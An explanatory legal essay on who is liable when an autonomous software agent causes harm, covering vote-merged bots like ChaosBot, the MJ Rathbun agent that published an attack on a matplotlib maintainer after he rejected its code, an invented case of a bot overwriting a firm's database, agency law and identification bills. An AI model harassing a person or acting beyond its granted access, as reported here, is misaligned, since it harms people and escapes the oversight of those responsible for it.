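# Who is liable for the actions of an autonomous software agent that no one directly controls

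## What it means for no one to control a software agent, and what the law asks

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. If it causes damage, the victim cannot sue it, because courts give orders only to people, companies and other bodies that the law recognises. Working out which of these, if any, must pay is hardest when no one involved decided what the program did.

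ChaosBot was a deliberate attempt to build a program like that. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its code repository to 22 May 2017. Anyone could copy the code, alter it and submit the result as a "pull request", a proposed change to shared code. If enough people voted for the proposal, ChaosBot merged it into its own code and restarted to run the new version.

According to the early README of ChaosBot (a README is the introductory file in a code repository), people voted on proposals with thumbs-up and thumbs-down emoji or with a formal code review, and each proposal began with its author's vote in favour. A vote's weight was the logarithm of the voter's follower count, with "some low follower count" as the base. If the base were 10, a voter with 10 followers would count for 1 and a voter with 1,000 followers for 3, so popular users had more say without overwhelming everyone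 else. A proposal also had to reach a threshold, a percentage of the number of people watching the repository. The founders told voters to vote against bad changes rather than rely on the threshold to block them.

Voters could and did change these rules. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Chaosthebot/Chaos issues and pull requests* lists an accepted proposal titled "For a true democracy all valid votes must be equal". By the time of a later ChaosBot README, votes were no longer weighted and voting closed after two or three hours. Voters also accepted a change called "Need more chaos", which apparently removed voting. The change crashed the server, and the project went back to democracy. Later, a single contributor took control through one merged change and gave it up through another.

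ChaosBot had root access (full administrator rights) to its server, so a successful proposal could install software or do almost anything else on that machine. The README's suggestions for what the bot might become included "Provide some useful service to people" and "Be malicious". When a merge broke ChaosBot, a person restarted the server and added one to a public count of deaths. The count was two in the early README and nine in the later one.

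Other people have built similar systems. According to its README, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Bot Will Accept Anything*, botwillacceptanything would merge any proposal with enough votes, "even changes to the bot's voting code", though that bot ran without root access. OpenChaos, which a developer known as Max started in January 2026, originally merged the most popular proposal once a week. In *From Twitch Plays Pokemon to Open Chaos*, tumf (2026) described the merging as automatic and noted that it required no minimum number of votes or share of approval.

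Merging in OpenChaos was not quite automatic. In *What Happened When I Let the Internet Decide What Code Gets Merged*, Max (2026) recalled merging the first winning proposal personally, after closing dozens of others as spam and pushing two fixes to the vote counter without asking anyone. In the second week, as Max wrote in *I let the internet vote on what code gets merged weekly*, voters chose daily merges by a net 788 votes, and a proposal to merge with no human trigger was waiting its turn. Under the project's README, the maintainer could also reject obviously malicious content. A project can advertise itself as ungoverned while one person keeps some control over it, and a court would care more about that control than about the advertising.

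### Four things "no one controls it" can mean

People who say that no one controls a software agent may mean any of the following:

- No one directs each act.
- No one can predict the act.
- No one can stop the program.
- No one can find out who is behind it.

An agent may be autonomous, its user may be impossible to identify, or both, and the two conditions matter to different parts of a legal claim. Lawyers who write about autonomy tend to concentrate on the program. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the statement's marks of autonomy as unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. These marks don't cover whether anyone can identify the user, which may decide a victim's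 claim.

ChaosBot only loosely fit the description "no one directs each act." A person wrote each change and human voters approved it, but no single person approved changes on the project's behalf. Changes were merged based on the vote count.

Nobody could have predicted which proposals would win or what each would do to a live server, but the kind of trouble was easier to foresee. The founders had given strangers a way to get administrator rights on a working machine connected to the internet, and had included malice in the list of suggestions. It would be hard for them to claim afterwards that they had never considered the possibility of a malicious change.

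Someone could easily have stopped the bot. It stopped running nine times and resumed because a person restarted it, so leaving it off would have ended the experiment. Root access does not change this, because it gives a program control inside a rented machine but not over the account that pays the rent. The host, which supplies the machine, can also cut it off. People would lose this ability to stop such bots only if the bots ran on many people's machines at once, as some have proposed.

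A claimant also had a way to trace someone behind ChaosBot. Somebody rented the server and registered the domain name chaosthebot.com, and companies that sell those services usually hold payment details. The voters were harder to trace, since most of them left only a username.

A real incident from 2026 has a different mix. A software agent with the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library for the Python language. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, and an article attacking him appeared on the program's blog. In mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward without giving a name. (An operator is whoever sets a software agent running and gives it its goal, accounts or permissions.)

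The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, reproduces the operator's statement. In it, the operator described telling the program to find and fix bugs in scientific software, mostly sending it replies of five to ten words, and answering its reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the hit piece or reading it before publication. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the program wrote it without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as a program. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the piece, but he set out the evidence for each possibility, including that the operator's story could not be verified.

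Probably no one directed that act, but someone could have stopped the program and left it running for six days after the article was published. The operator also used several AI models from different providers, so that no single company could see everything the program was doing. For anyone thinking of suing, not knowing the operator's name was a bigger obstacle than the program's independence.

### The legal ideas

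A legal person is a human, company or other body that the law allows to own property, owe duties and be sued. Humans have this status automatically, while a company gets it by registration and is then legally separate from its shareholders. Programs do not have it. The Law Commission concluded in *AI and the Law* (2025) that, because nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in England and Wales, it is necessary to find a human or corporate person who can be held responsible for it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the same position.

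When a defendant loses a lawsuit, the court orders it to pay, and officials can seize its property if it refuses. A program has no legal duty to break and no property to seize, so a claim against the program alone fails, even when the program clearly did the damage. Unless the claimant can connect the damage to a legal person, the claimant bears the loss.

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information, and the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal treated the chatbot as "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The case was easy in one respect, because the airline ran the website and nobody disputed whose it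 was.

The people behind botwillacceptanything went further, using their "Autonomous Software License" to declare that the software owned itself, that no human law had jurisdiction over it, and that no human or legal entity would be liable for its actions. (Someone suggested a modified version for ChaosBot, whose repository carries the ordinary MIT licence.) Such a declaration has very little legal effect. A licence is permission from the code's rights holders to its users. It may limit what those users can claim, but it doesn't bind a stranger whose files the bot destroys, because the stranger never agreed to it. And software can own itself only if the law already treats software as a person, which the licence assumes.

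**Civil and criminal liability.** In a civil case, the victim sues, usually for money, and must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to punish and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. The Law Commission stressed that this must be a person's state of mind, not the AI system's. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, notes that criminal law has traditionally targeted a technology's operator, and that systems able to plan and act by themselves strain this approach.

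Most civil claims for accidental damage depend on fault, usually negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products, is often strict. The difference matters for software agents because an operator who took every sensible precaution has a good defence to a negligence claim but may have none to a strict liability claim.

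Under **vicarious liability**, one person, usually an employer, is liable for another person's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on the job, the employer pays, even if the employer was not careless. This rule does not work with a software agent in the driver's place, because the employer's liability depends on the driver's, and a program cannot be liable. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, report that the Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for an AI tool for this reason.

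**Attribution** is the legal step of treating an act or state of mind as belonging to a particular legal person. It is necessary for companies, which act and know things only through somebody. In English criminal law, courts generally look for a human whose acts and state of mind they can treat as the company's, and they may find no one if a program did the act and no employee knew of it.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and usually also that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. A defendant may reply that some unconnected event intervened. Opaque AI models make the "but for" test harder to apply, because experts may be unable to explain why the model produced what it did. With a bot that merges code changes by vote, the code history may show exactly which change did the damage, but if that change won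 by 40 votes, each voter can point out that it would have passed without them. Under the ordinary test, no single voter caused the harm, though courts make some exceptions where several causes would each have been enough to produce it.

The Law Commission illustrated foreseeability with the example of a household robot that had passed an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone, then injured an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one knows. In negligence, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. So although the makers would call the injury unforeseeable, it may be enough that a robot moving around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby somehow. The Commission said that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers could still win if they took all reasonable care, which is a stronger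 defence than arguing that no one could have predicted the injury.

It is possible that nobody is liable. The Law Commission calls such cases "liability gaps", but it does not treat every gap as a defect, because plenty of harm that humans cause leads to no liability either. The Taskforce was more confident, concluding that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) describes the Taskforce's statement as covering only private law and harms that no one intended. The statement is the opinion of expert lawyers, not a statute or a judgment.

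### An invented case

The Air Canada ruling dealt with a chatbot on a company's own website, so a harder case has to be hypothetical. In this one, a hobbyist with $60,000 in assets rents a server and starts an open-source bot that runs on a commercial AI model. The bot writes changes to its own code and merges those that win an online vote among strangers. After 300 merges, an untested change makes the bot overwrite a small firm's customer database, and the firm loses $400,000.

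Human review of merges would have cost $5,000 a year and reduced the yearly chance of such a loss from 2% to 0.5%.

The invented case has two variants. In variant B, the operator is a company instead of a hobbyist. In variant C, the bot runs on fifty volunteers' machines, and a shared cryptocurrency wallet pays for it.

The hobbyist in the invented case is the operator, and the company that rents out the server is the host. There are two sets of developers, the company that built the AI model and the people who wrote the open-source program around it, as well as the voters. Humans wrote ChaosBot's changes, but here a model wrote the change that did the damage, and the people who voted for it may not have understood it. No one directed or predicted the overwriting of the database. But the hobbyist could have switched the server off on any day before it happened, and the host knows who pays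 the bill. Variant C is worse for the firm because switching off one machine would leave forty-nine running, and a wallet need not identify its owner.

Even in the simplest version, if the firm wins in full and takes everything the hobbyist owns, it is still $340,000 short. That gives its lawyer a reason to look for other defendants with more assets.

A sensible lawyer for the firm would first identify who was involved, since every other step depends on having someone to sue. The lawyer would then ask whether the law might treat the bot as the operator's employee or legal agent (someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control). If it did, the operator could be liable without having been careless. In variant B, the lawyer would also ask whether the company has committed a crime, and whose intent would count. Negligence is the most likely claim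 against the hobbyist, and the cost of human review matters a good deal to it. The developers might be liable under product liability law, though it is hard to argue that a program was defective when supplied if it has since rewritten itself 300 times. Variant C raises all of these questions again, but with no obvious owner to sue. If these claims fail, or succeed against someone who cannot pay, the remaining options are mostly proposals for new law: strict liability backed by compulsory insurance, or legal personality for the software.

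## Finding the people behind the software agent

The lawyer should first list everyone involved in the program, even people who seem unlikely to be liable, because the evidence against one person is often in someone else's records.

The lawyer then asks whether each person could have prevented the act, noticed it or stopped it. The table shows the answers for the invented case.

| Who | Prevent it? | Notice it? | Stop it? |
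|---|---|---|---|
| Company that built the AI model | Perhaps, by training the model to be more careful with data | Unlikely; it saw one customer's requests among millions | Yes, by closing the customer's account, if it had known |
| Authors of the original bot program | Yes, by building in a test stage | Only if they followed this particular copy | No; they had no access to the server |
| Operator (the hobbyist) | Probably; human review would have cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% | Yes, by reading the merges | Yes, by switching off the server |
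| Account holder (also the hobbyist, unless someone lent a password or a card) | Yes, by withholding access | Perhaps, from bills or alerts | Yes, by cancelling the account or changing the password |
| Host | Hardly; hosts don't inspect what each customer runs | Only if the traffic looked abusive | Yes, by cutting off the server |
| Contributors of earlier code | Perhaps, though the bot itself wrote the fatal change | Only if they were still reading the code | No, except by proposing a reversal |
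| Voters | Together, yes; alone, probably not | Yes, if they had tested the change | No; a new vote would have come too late |
| Whoever profits (apparently nobody here) | Yes, by paying for review | Depends on how closely they watched | Yes, by withdrawing the money |

Only the hobbyist could have done all three. The host and the model company could have stopped the bot and can probably afford $400,000, but neither had any reason to look at it. The voters had the best opportunity to read the change, but each had almost no power.

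The table doesn't show how the bot got write access to the firm's database, which the lawyer would want to know on the first day. If the firm gave the hobbyist a password for an earlier job, there may be a contract, and the firm will have to explain why the password still worked. If the bot found a leaked password, the claim looks more like a hacking claim. The defence will also ask why the firm had no backup.

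Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, sorts software agents into five levels of autonomy. It would place liability mostly on the user at the lowest level and more of it on developers and providers at the highest. It borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which shifts responsibility away from a person who no longer controls the driving. The analogy fits a consumer who buys a finished product, but it fits the hobbyist badly, because a passenger doesn't choose how the car works, whereas the hobbyist chose to replace human review with strangers' votes.

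### From the damage back to a name

If the firm's database kept a log, it should contain the time of the overwriting, the database account the bot used and the network address it connected from. Public registries list the company that holds each network address, so the lawyer can use them to find the host. The host can then match the address to a customer, but it needs the exact time because hosts reassign addresses. Its file on that customer will usually include an email address, payment details and a list of logins.

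All this ties the act to an account, but not always to a person. People share passwords, thieves use stolen cards, and some operators give a software agent its own accounts. Payment records are often the best link to a real name, since banks have to check who their customers are.

The bot's version history is better evidence of what changed than of who changed it. Git, the system that most open-source projects use to track changes, computes an identifier for each version from its contents, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect tampering. But Git records whatever name the author enters, so the name is unreliable unless the author also signed the change cryptographically. To connect a change or a vote to a person, the lawyer needs the login records of the site that hosted the project.

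Prompts, the instructions that people and programs send to an AI model, are the best evidence of what the operator wanted and knew. The operator's server may hold them, and the model company may keep a copy for a while. In the invented case, the server's copy could be lost, because a bot that can overwrite someone else's database may also be able to overwrite its own logs.

The lawyer should therefore write to everyone on the list at once and ask them to preserve their records. A person who expects to be sued can face serious penalties for destroying evidence. But a host that is not a party to the case often has no duty to keep anything until it receives a formal demand, and it may routinely delete old logs.

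In the United States, a claimant who doesn't know the defendant's name can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to gather evidence early. The claimant can then serve a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, on the host or the payment company. The federal Stored Communications Act generally prevents email and cloud providers from giving private litigants the contents of customers' communications, but lets them hand over account records. The firm can therefore subpoena such a provider to seek the hobbyist's name, then demand the messages from the hobbyist.

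English courts can require a party to disclose information by making a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 House of Lords case. The applicant must show that someone has arguably committed a wrong and that the applicant needs the information to act against that person. The party holding the information must also have become mixed up in the wrong, even if innocently, as a host would. The applicant normally pays that party's costs.

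American courts require more when the claim is about anonymous speech. Under the test a New Jersey appeals court set in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), the claimant must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Someone defamed by a software agent might face this test, but a firm whose database an agent wiped usually would not.

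### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, a software agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that the article accused him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom", and that it combined research into his coding history with invented details. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run AI models as agents on their own computers.

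For days nobody admitted to running MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh asked people with OpenClaw programs, in a post on The Shamblog, to check whether this one was theirs, and he offered to deal with the owner anonymously. As proof of control, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of MJ Rathbun's accounts.

Shambaugh meanwhile collected the program's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, using a method that a reader named Robert Lehmann had sent him. MJ Rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was doing the posting, because a person would have stopped to sleep. It is much weaker evidence that nobody told the program what to post, because the operator could have sent it a message at any point.

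The program's output did not help identify the people behind it. A comment from its account referred to guidance from an operator but, according to Shambaugh, also described the program as having deployed itself.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and said the program had run on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with its own accounts. Shambaugh noted on The Shamblog that the operator could upload to MJ Rathbun's blog, which tied the operator to the program but not to a legal identity. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the program's posts had straight ones, so a person had probably written it in a word processor. Shambaugh never published a name. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but kept them private because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive.

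The most useful missing evidence was a dated record of edits to MJ Rathbun's "soul" document. OpenClaw programs read this file, a plain-English description of the character they should adopt, and can also edit it. MJ Rathbun's version included "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech. The operator claimed not to know when those lines had appeared. If the operator typed them, they are the operator's own instructions and make an aggressive response easier to foresee. If the program added them, a claimant would have to argue that the operator should have been checking the file. An edit history might have settled who added the lines, but the only activity logs available to Shambaugh covered what the program did on GitHub.

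Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that attacks like this could happen at scale with "zero traceability". That was close to the truth for a member of the public with only a blog and a GitHub account to go on, but it is probably too strong for a claimant with a subpoena. GitHub would have had an email address and login records, and any commercial model provider would have had a billing account. The operator switched between providers, which would have left records in more places. Someone who took real care, running a model at home and using a network service that hides the user's IP address, would be much harder to find.

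### Sub-agents and copies

The search gets harder when one program starts others. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts several subordinate programs, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and may not know that the ScraperBots exist. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the distance between the instruction and the copying protects the user, who didn't know about the infringement and had no practical way to supervise it.

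When software agents start other programs, it can be hard to collect evidence as well as to establish fault. The victim's log may identify only a "ScraperBot", and a temporary program may leave few records when it finishes. To trace the activity back to the user, an investigator needs a record of which program started which, with what instruction and under whose account. Interface adds that a software agent may also pass tasks to people or to other companies' programs, and each hand-off adds another party to identify.

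For tracing, the number of programs matters less than the number of accounts. About 700 software agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, but they all belonged to OpenAI. Tracing becomes difficult when subordinate programs run on different hosts and different people pay for them.

Copies raise a separate problem of identity. Anyone can download the invented bot and run it under the same name, and the copy's version history will match the original's up to the day the two separated. The firm must prove which copy reached its database, and the code alone may not be enough. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy that a program made on a stranger's computer might have no paying customer behind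 it.

### Proposals for identification

After his experience, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify software agents, trace their owners and hold operators liable, and that platforms would have a duty to enforce. Several proposals from 2026 cover parts of this.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, is mainly a competition bill. Its official title begins "To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Large online platforms would have to admit "custodial user agents", programs that a consumer has authorised to shop, post or manage accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that, in return, the companies providing these programs would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and keep auditable records. The FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules. The summary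 *AI AGENT Act*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, adds that a program would have to make clear to outside websites that it had valid authorisation.

That would help a shop identify whose program has just placed an order. It would do little for the firm in the invented case, because the bill is written for consumers who get their software agents from a provider, and the hobbyist provides nothing to anyone. It also does not settle who pays when a registered program does something its user never authorised.

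In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. The bill would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards for finding every software agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, and cutting off its access. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) specifies that verification should rest on more than "a vendor's word". The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

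If the small firm had followed such standards, it might have spotted the bot's access before the loss and known whom to call. But Sabin reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations and put pressure mainly on federal contractors. Other AI bills had made little progress in that session of Congress.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method for courts that needs no registry. A court would examine how a program worked and treat its findings as evidence about the people who shaped it. It would use the program's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw an "operational agency graph", a diagram of how the people, companies and programs affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility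 among developers, deployers and users, without making the program a legal person.

In the invented case, the graph would have arrows running to the database from the model that wrote the change, the voters who approved it and the hobbyist who set up the bot without human review. The missing review would count as a weak safety feature, and the court would trace it to the hobbyist. This organises the evidence sensibly and stops defendants from treating the program's independence as a complete defence. It is less clear how well the method works for a bot that has rewritten itself 300 times. A safety feature, or the lack of one, may no longer reflect any one person's choice, so the court would need a separate graph for each important version. It would also need the logs and a name for each point on the graph.

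Blycha and colleagues want to create that evidence in advance. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that a program exists and that someone gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to let it act. For example, an employee may give a program the password to the company's bank account without any right to do so. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would enter each program in a registry that ties it to an identified legal person. Each program would come with machine-readable rules, which the system would check when the program acted. The responsible person could also revoke the program's authority.

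Under AULA, the hobbyist's bot might have had permission only to change its own code, so an attempt to write to the firm's database would have failed the check. This works only if both sides use the system. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they list a threat model and empirical validation as open questions. They also claim that ordinary legal processes will be "overwhelmingly inadequate" for tracing responsibility. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest version of the invented case, where one rented server and one payment card lead to the hobbyist. It seems more plausible for chains of programs that cross several companies.

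### Privacy, evasion and open-source software

A public register of operators would expose many people who have done nothing wrong. Shambaugh had a real grievance and still thought it unwise to publish clues about one operator. Detailed logs are also a privacy risk, because a software agent that handles someone's email and shopping will produce a record of that person's life. Warner's bill would restrict what providers do with user data but also require them to keep records that others can audit, and those two aims are in tension. In the United States, a law requiring every program that posts text to display its owner's name would probably face a constitutional challenge, since the Supreme Court has long protected anonymous speech.

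A system like car number plates could be a compromise. A program would carry an identifier that anyone can see, while the registry would keep the operator's name private until a court ordered disclosure. This would let the firm find out who the operator is and spare most operators from publicity, provided that someone checks the names when people register.

Under Warner's bill, that checking might be minimal. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that the draft would let the FTC register providers based on their own attestations. A program can also avoid the registered entrance by controlling an ordinary web browser as if it were the user, which Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill does not address. This kind of disguise has already led to a lawsuit. According to The National Law Review, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November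 2025, alleging that Perplexity's software agent broke the rules for identifying itself to Amazon's systems.

Another House bill, the Office of Representative Laurel Lee's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, would target disguised programs directly by forbidding people to deploy or direct a "stealth bot" to access a website. A staff summary in The Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* mentions civil penalties. But imposing a penalty, like claiming damages, requires finding the person responsible. Websites could instead refuse every program that lacks a verified identity, as Blycha and colleagues recommend for organisations. That would work without catching anyone, but it would also shut out harmless programs whose owners never registered.

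Many of those harmless programs would be open source. Developers of an open-source bot usually don't know who has downloaded it, so they cannot register its operators, and anyone who dislikes an identification feature can delete it from their own copy. Listing a self-modifying bot by its code wouldn't help either, because the entry would be out of date after the next merge. It makes more sense to register whoever runs the program than the volunteers who wrote it. Even so, a person running an open model on a home computer needs neither a model company nor a host, so neither has customer records for that person. Shambaugh pointed out that people had already installed the software behind MJ Rathbun on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and a new registration law would not remove those copies.

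## Treating the program as someone's legal agent or employee

Once the lawyer in the invented case has the hobbyist's name, the firm needs a legal reason to make the hobbyist pay for what the bot did. The most convenient would be that the bot was working for the hobbyist, because then the firm would not have to prove that the hobbyist did anything wrong.

Agency law includes the rules for when a legal agent's dealings bind the principal, as when a shop's buyer orders stock. American lawyers also treat an employer's liability for its employees' wrongs, the main form of vicarious liability, as part of agency law. Judges developed these rules for humans and companies. The rules work fairly well for a software agent's contracts, but much less well for the damage it does to strangers.

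### What makes someone a legal agent

The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, so the Restatement is not binding, but courts often follow it. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency has three elements:

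- The principal and the legal agent both assent to the relationship.
- The legal agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The legal agent is subject to the principal's control.

The relationship is also fiduciary, which means that the legal agent owes the principal loyalty.

Paying for someone's activity, or hoping to gain from it, does not make a person a principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with *Batzel v. Smith*, a case about an email that accused a woman of owning looted paintings. A website operator published the email, and the woman sued the operator, the sender and a sponsor that had given the site $8,000. The judges disagreed about the operator but all agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's acts, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the site published.

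A legal agent can bind the principal only with authority. The agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the program that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, had told it "you respond, dont ask me". A human assistant given that instruction would have had actual authority to answer comments, but probably not to publish invented details about a critic.

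An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent is authorized and the principal did something to create that belief. DeMott describes a man who bought old railcars using an email address at another company's domain. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued that company. The court held that giving someone an email address does not suggest that they may buy railcars on the company's behalf. But in 1917, a court held Thomas Edison's record company to contracts that its representative had made with singers. The company had privately told the representative to pay the singers only out of each concert's revenue, but they had no reason to expect this unusual limit.

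No program, however clever, meets the definition of a legal agent. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that only a person who can hold rights and owe obligations may be a principal or a legal agent. A program is an "instrumentality" of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other faulty tool. DeMott adds that the malfunction is not like an employee's "frolic", in which the employee acts for their own purposes and the employer is not liable.

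The comparison with a typewriter no longer fits well, because a user can give a program a goal and leave it to choose the method. The Restatement leaves some room for change by describing programs as instrumentalities "at present". But the legal reason for the rule is that programs are not legal persons, and improving them does not change their legal status.

### Contracts are the easier case

A program's contracts are fairly easy to attribute to its user because a person can agree in advance to terms they have not seen. The owner of a ticket machine offers to sell a ticket to anyone who puts in the money, and doesn't need to know that a particular customer has done so. The same reasoning applies to a program that places orders.

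American statutes apply this reasoning to what they call an "electronic agent", a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. The term is misleading, because the official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. UETA is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts version of one section, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms.

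The comments to UETA give the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. The order counts as the act of the computer's owner, just as if an authorised employee had typed it. The drafters admitted that this might seem obvious, but they wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine.

Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This removes one objection to the contract, but courts must still use other law to decide whose action it was.

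If the bot in the invented case had used the hobbyist's account to rent a second server, the host would have a good claim against the hobbyist for the rent. The hobbyist gave the bot access to the account, and it would not matter that nobody had read the order.

UETA's drafters did not say how far a user's responsibility should extend when a program rewrites itself. They assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they quoted a 1996 article that imagined programs able to "modify the instructions in their own programs". They suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of such programs.

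UETA gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 may be able to cancel the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The Act gives no such protection to someone whose own program makes the error. That person must rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which may not help much.

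### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The leading case on mistakes in automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program designed almost entirely by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program could no longer fetch them, and Quoine's exchange began to run out of offers. Boonen had given B2C2's program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency), so that it could keep running when there were too few offers to work from.

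Quoine's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, about 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was 0.04, so this was roughly 250 times higher. B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

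Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A contract may fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it, but no human on either side knew that these contracts were being made. The majority noted that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They therefore asked whether its programmer, Boonen, had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and in order to profit from the mistake.

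The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the majority accepted this finding. They also thought the customers' mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not the terms of the contracts. The contracts remained valid, and Quoine lost on that claim.

Jonathan Mance dissented and would have reversed the trades. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he believed any such trader would have seen a serious error. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning with a subject line that began "Major Quoine database breakdown".

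Mance's test is easier to apply to a program built on a modern AI model, because it does not depend on what a programmer was thinking. But it would make traders less sure that their contracts were final, since a judge could later decide that the price was too strange.

The majority's test is harder to apply to the bot in the invented case, where a model wrote the changes and strangers approved them. But the majority also counted anything that the programmer or "the person running the algorithm" learned after the programming and before the contract was made. If the bot had been placing absurd orders for a week and the hobbyist had noticed, a court could take that into account. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

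### The airline's argument about its chatbot

In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the same website ruled out applications after travel.

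This defence was strange because the airline would normally have been liable if a human employee had carelessly given customers wrong information at work. The defence could succeed only if the chatbot was independent of the airline, which is how the tribunal understood the argument before rejecting it.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It held the airline liable for its own carelessness rather than for a wrong committed by the chatbot.

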